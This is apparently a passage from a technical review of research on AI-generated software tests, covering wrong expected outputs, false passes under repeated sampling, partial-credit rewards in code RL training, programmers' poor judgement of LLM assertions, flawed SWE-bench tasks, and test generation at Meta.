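Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, found far fewer wrong expected outputs. They used three small services, including one for booking rooms, each with ten written requirements. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times and wrote its own tests. Another copy of the model, which had not seen that conversation, then wrote tests from the specification. In some versions, it also read the finished program and added more tests.

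All the finished programs were correct, so Sion and April measured detection on 46 faults that they or other models had planted in reference versions. The builder's own tests caught 85% of them. The second copy caught 95% when it worked from the specification first and then the program. Replacing the second copy with GPT-5.5 did not improve on the builder's tests, though one pair of models is weak evidence about whether a different provider helps in general. Across the verifiers, only 0.7% to 2.3% of tests had wrong expected outputs.

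The first count of invalid tests was much higher, at 7% to 11%. The software that ran the tests called every test function without arguments, so any test that needed arguments failed on every program. This defect accounted for 282 of the 323 tests counted as invalid. It was discovered when the model that had built a service rejected the failures as errors in the tests. The software that runs the tests can therefore cause more false alarms than the model that writes them.

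Even a low error rate is a problem if a single failed test blocks a release. If 0.7% of tests are wrong and the errors are independent, a set of 100 tests contains at least one wrong test about half the time. After Sion and April corrected the defect, the tests from their most thorough verifier still blocked 8 of 15 correct programs. Most of the wrong tests required behaviour that the specification left open, such as accepting passwords with characters that cannot be encoded.

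To compare this with the regression-testing experiment, the fairest measure is the share of tests that fail on correct code.

| | Charoosaei and colleagues | Konstantinou and colleagues | Sion and April |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model read | Old code and faulty code | Task description, with or without faulty code | Precise specification, sometimes with a correct program |
| Faults | Small edits that the project's tests missed | Models' own mistakes, chosen to be hard to detect | Small edits to three small services |
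| Tests that fail on correct code | 28–54% | not reported | 0.7–2.3% |
| Faults detected | 2.4–4.8% | 14–25% | 85–95% |

The settings differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to one cause. Konstantinou and colleagues changed only what the model read and saw a clear effect, but one much smaller than the differences in the table. Sion and April also used stronger models and whole sets of tests, while Charoosaei and colleagues had one test per fault and kept tests that the model had failed to repair.

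### How many accepted programs are correct

Tests that miss faults cause false passes, and generating more programs does not remove them. Let *p* be the share of generated programs that are correct and *f* the chance that a wrong program passes all the tests. If every correct program passes, then

share of accepted programs that are correct = p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

If 20% of programs are correct and 10% of wrong programs pass the tests, 71% of accepted programs are correct. The table also shows this percentage for better tests and for a harder problem.

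| Correct programs among those generated | 10% of wrong programs pass | 1% of wrong programs pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 71% | 96% |
| 2% | 17% | 67% |

The number of programs does not appear in the formula, so generating more of them does not make a passing program more likely to be correct. In the first case in the table, ten attempts have a 96% chance of producing a program that passes, but the chance that this program is correct stays at 71%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) explains why repeated sampling looks attractive. A system can keep generating programs until one is correct, and the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt rises predictably as the number of attempts grows by several orders of magnitude, although unit tests can't always identify the correct attempt.

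More attempts can make accepted programs less reliable when problems vary in difficulty. Suppose a model writes correct programs half the time on easy problems and never on hard ones, the two kinds are equally common, and 10% of wrong programs pass. With one attempt per problem, 77% of accepted programs are correct. With unlimited attempts, the system eventually accepts a program for every problem, including the hard ones, and only 45% are correct. It solves 45% of problems instead of 25%, but it also returns a wrong program for the other 55%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong program would do.

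The formula is also based on better tests than many real ones. Generated tests missed the faults that Konstantinou and colleagues selected about 75% of the time, even when the test generator had not seen the faulty code. With *f* at 75%, passing the tests would raise a program's chance of being correct only from 20% to 25%. Wrong expected outputs also reduce reliability. If they cause half of the correct programs to fail, the earlier 71% falls to 56%. The formula describes a system that accepts the first program to pass every test, so ranking programs by how many tests they pass or grouping them by behaviour may work better.

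### Rewards that tolerate wrong tests

Training with execution rewards depends on the same tests. In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the tests and limit the harm from those that remain wrong. In their system, RobustTests, a model reads several nearly correct programs and writes inputs that should make them fail. A reference solution supplies the expected outputs, and a separate program checks that each input follows the problem's rules.

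That program rejected about 30% of the tests, and a manual check found that about 10% of the rest were invalid. A reference solution does not fix invalid tests, because an input that breaks the rules has no right output, and two correct programs may handle it differently. If the invalid tests were spread randomly across problems and every correct program failed them, only 1.5% of correct programs would pass a set of 40 tests. Training on such sets with a pass-or-fail reward still worked, so the invalid tests must be concentrated in some problems or often be harmless.

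RobustTests gives partial credit. A program earns a reward of 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and otherwise a tenth of the share it passes. If one of 40 tests is wrong and a correct program fails only that test, it earns 0.0975, while a program that passes half of the tests earns 0.05. A pass-or-fail reward would give both 0. GRPO enlarges this small difference if no program in the group passes every test. Partial credit does not help when a wrong program makes the same mistake as the test and passes the rest, because that program earns the full 1.1.

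The table shows LiveCodeBench scores for Qwen3-32B after training.

| Tests used in training | Pass-or-fail reward | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Original CodeContests+ tests | 65.41 | 66.30 |
| RobustTests without the input check | 66.02 | 67.21 |
| RobustTests with the input check | 67.84 | 68.39 |

Partial credit helped most when the tests had more errors, as Zhang and colleagues intended. However, removing invalid inputs gained 1.8 points, compared with 1.2 for tolerating them. Some of the benefit from partial credit may also come from the denser reward. The method only works for problems that have a reference solution.

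### Whether programmers notice the errors

Human review may catch few errors in generated tests. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) gave 86 Python programmers short functions with assertions that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written. Each assertion stated a condition that the output must meet for every input, so it was more general than a unit test. The participants could assume that the function was correct and had to decide whether the assertion was.

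Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about as well as guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases, and more experienced programmers did no better. In the most extreme case, only 10% of participants noticed that an assertion was incorrect. The function returned the elements that two lists share, without duplicates, but the assertion kept duplicates from the first list, so it failed on some correct outputs.

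Explanatory comments did not improve accuracy, even when they described the assertion exactly. Participants who read comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% for those who had no comment. That difference was not statistically significant, but accuracy was significantly lower with incomplete comments than with exact ones. Incomplete comments also made participants more confident than no comment did, so a plausible explanation next to a generated test may make reviewers less careful.

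If 10% of a set of assertions were wrong and reviewers performed as they did in this study, 7% of the assertions they approved would still be wrong. They would also have rejected a quarter of the correct ones. Reviewers may do better with unit tests, since they can work through a single input by hand, but the study did not test this. In follow-up interviews, ten more programmers did best on assertions they could compare with the function's description clause by clause.

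### Errors in tests that people wrote

Human-written tests can also be flawed. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that models often failed, and found material flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One test imported a function by a name that the task never mentioned. Another set of tests covered three separate bugs in the mathematics library SymPy, while the task described only one.

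The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that models found difficult. But it amounts to 82 problems, so at least 16% of the 500 are flawed. The SWE-bench Verified results in earlier sections therefore likely understate how many issues the systems resolved. Comparisons between ways of selecting patches should be less affected, since the same tests graded all of them.

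OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but the company's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are also broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation because tasks taken from real projects could be too strict, too vague or misleading, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

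These figures count flawed tasks, so they are not directly comparable with the 0.7% to 2.3% of generated tests that Sion and April found to be wrong. One bad test can make a task flawed even if its many other tests are good. The errors are similar, though, because in both cases many of the bad tests require something that the written task doesn't specify.

### Generated tests in industrial use

Meta has tried generating tests that are supposed to fail. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) call them catching tests in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, because they are meant to catch a bug in a proposed code change before it enters the main code. Ordinary generated tests guard against later changes and must pass at first, a rule that hides existing faults. Reporting failures avoids this problem, but somebody has to deal with the false alarms.

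The researchers analysed 22,126 generated tests, using fixed rules and language models to filter out probable false alarms. They reported 41 possible bugs to engineers, who confirmed eight, including four that would have caused serious failures. Very few tests led to a confirmed bug, but stopping four serious failures could easily be worth the time engineers spent on 41 reports.

Naziri and colleagues had better results using documentation as the main authority on correct behavior. A coding agent wrote tests for ten widely used programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the compiler GCC. In 78% of the tests, the documentation stated the property being checked. In 41%, the test compared the output with that of another run or another program instead of checking a stated condition. The agent investigated each failure and revised the test if it suspected a false alarm.

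The researchers filed 180 bug reports from these tests, of which 44 duplicated reports by other people. Maintainers confirmed 65 of the remaining 136 and rejected three, while 68 were still waiting for an answer. In an earlier evaluation of the same agent with an older model, its developers judged only 28 of 50 highly ranked reports to be real bugs. Newly changed code at a company may also be harder to test this way than PostgreSQL or GCC, because the change's intended behaviour may not be documented yet.
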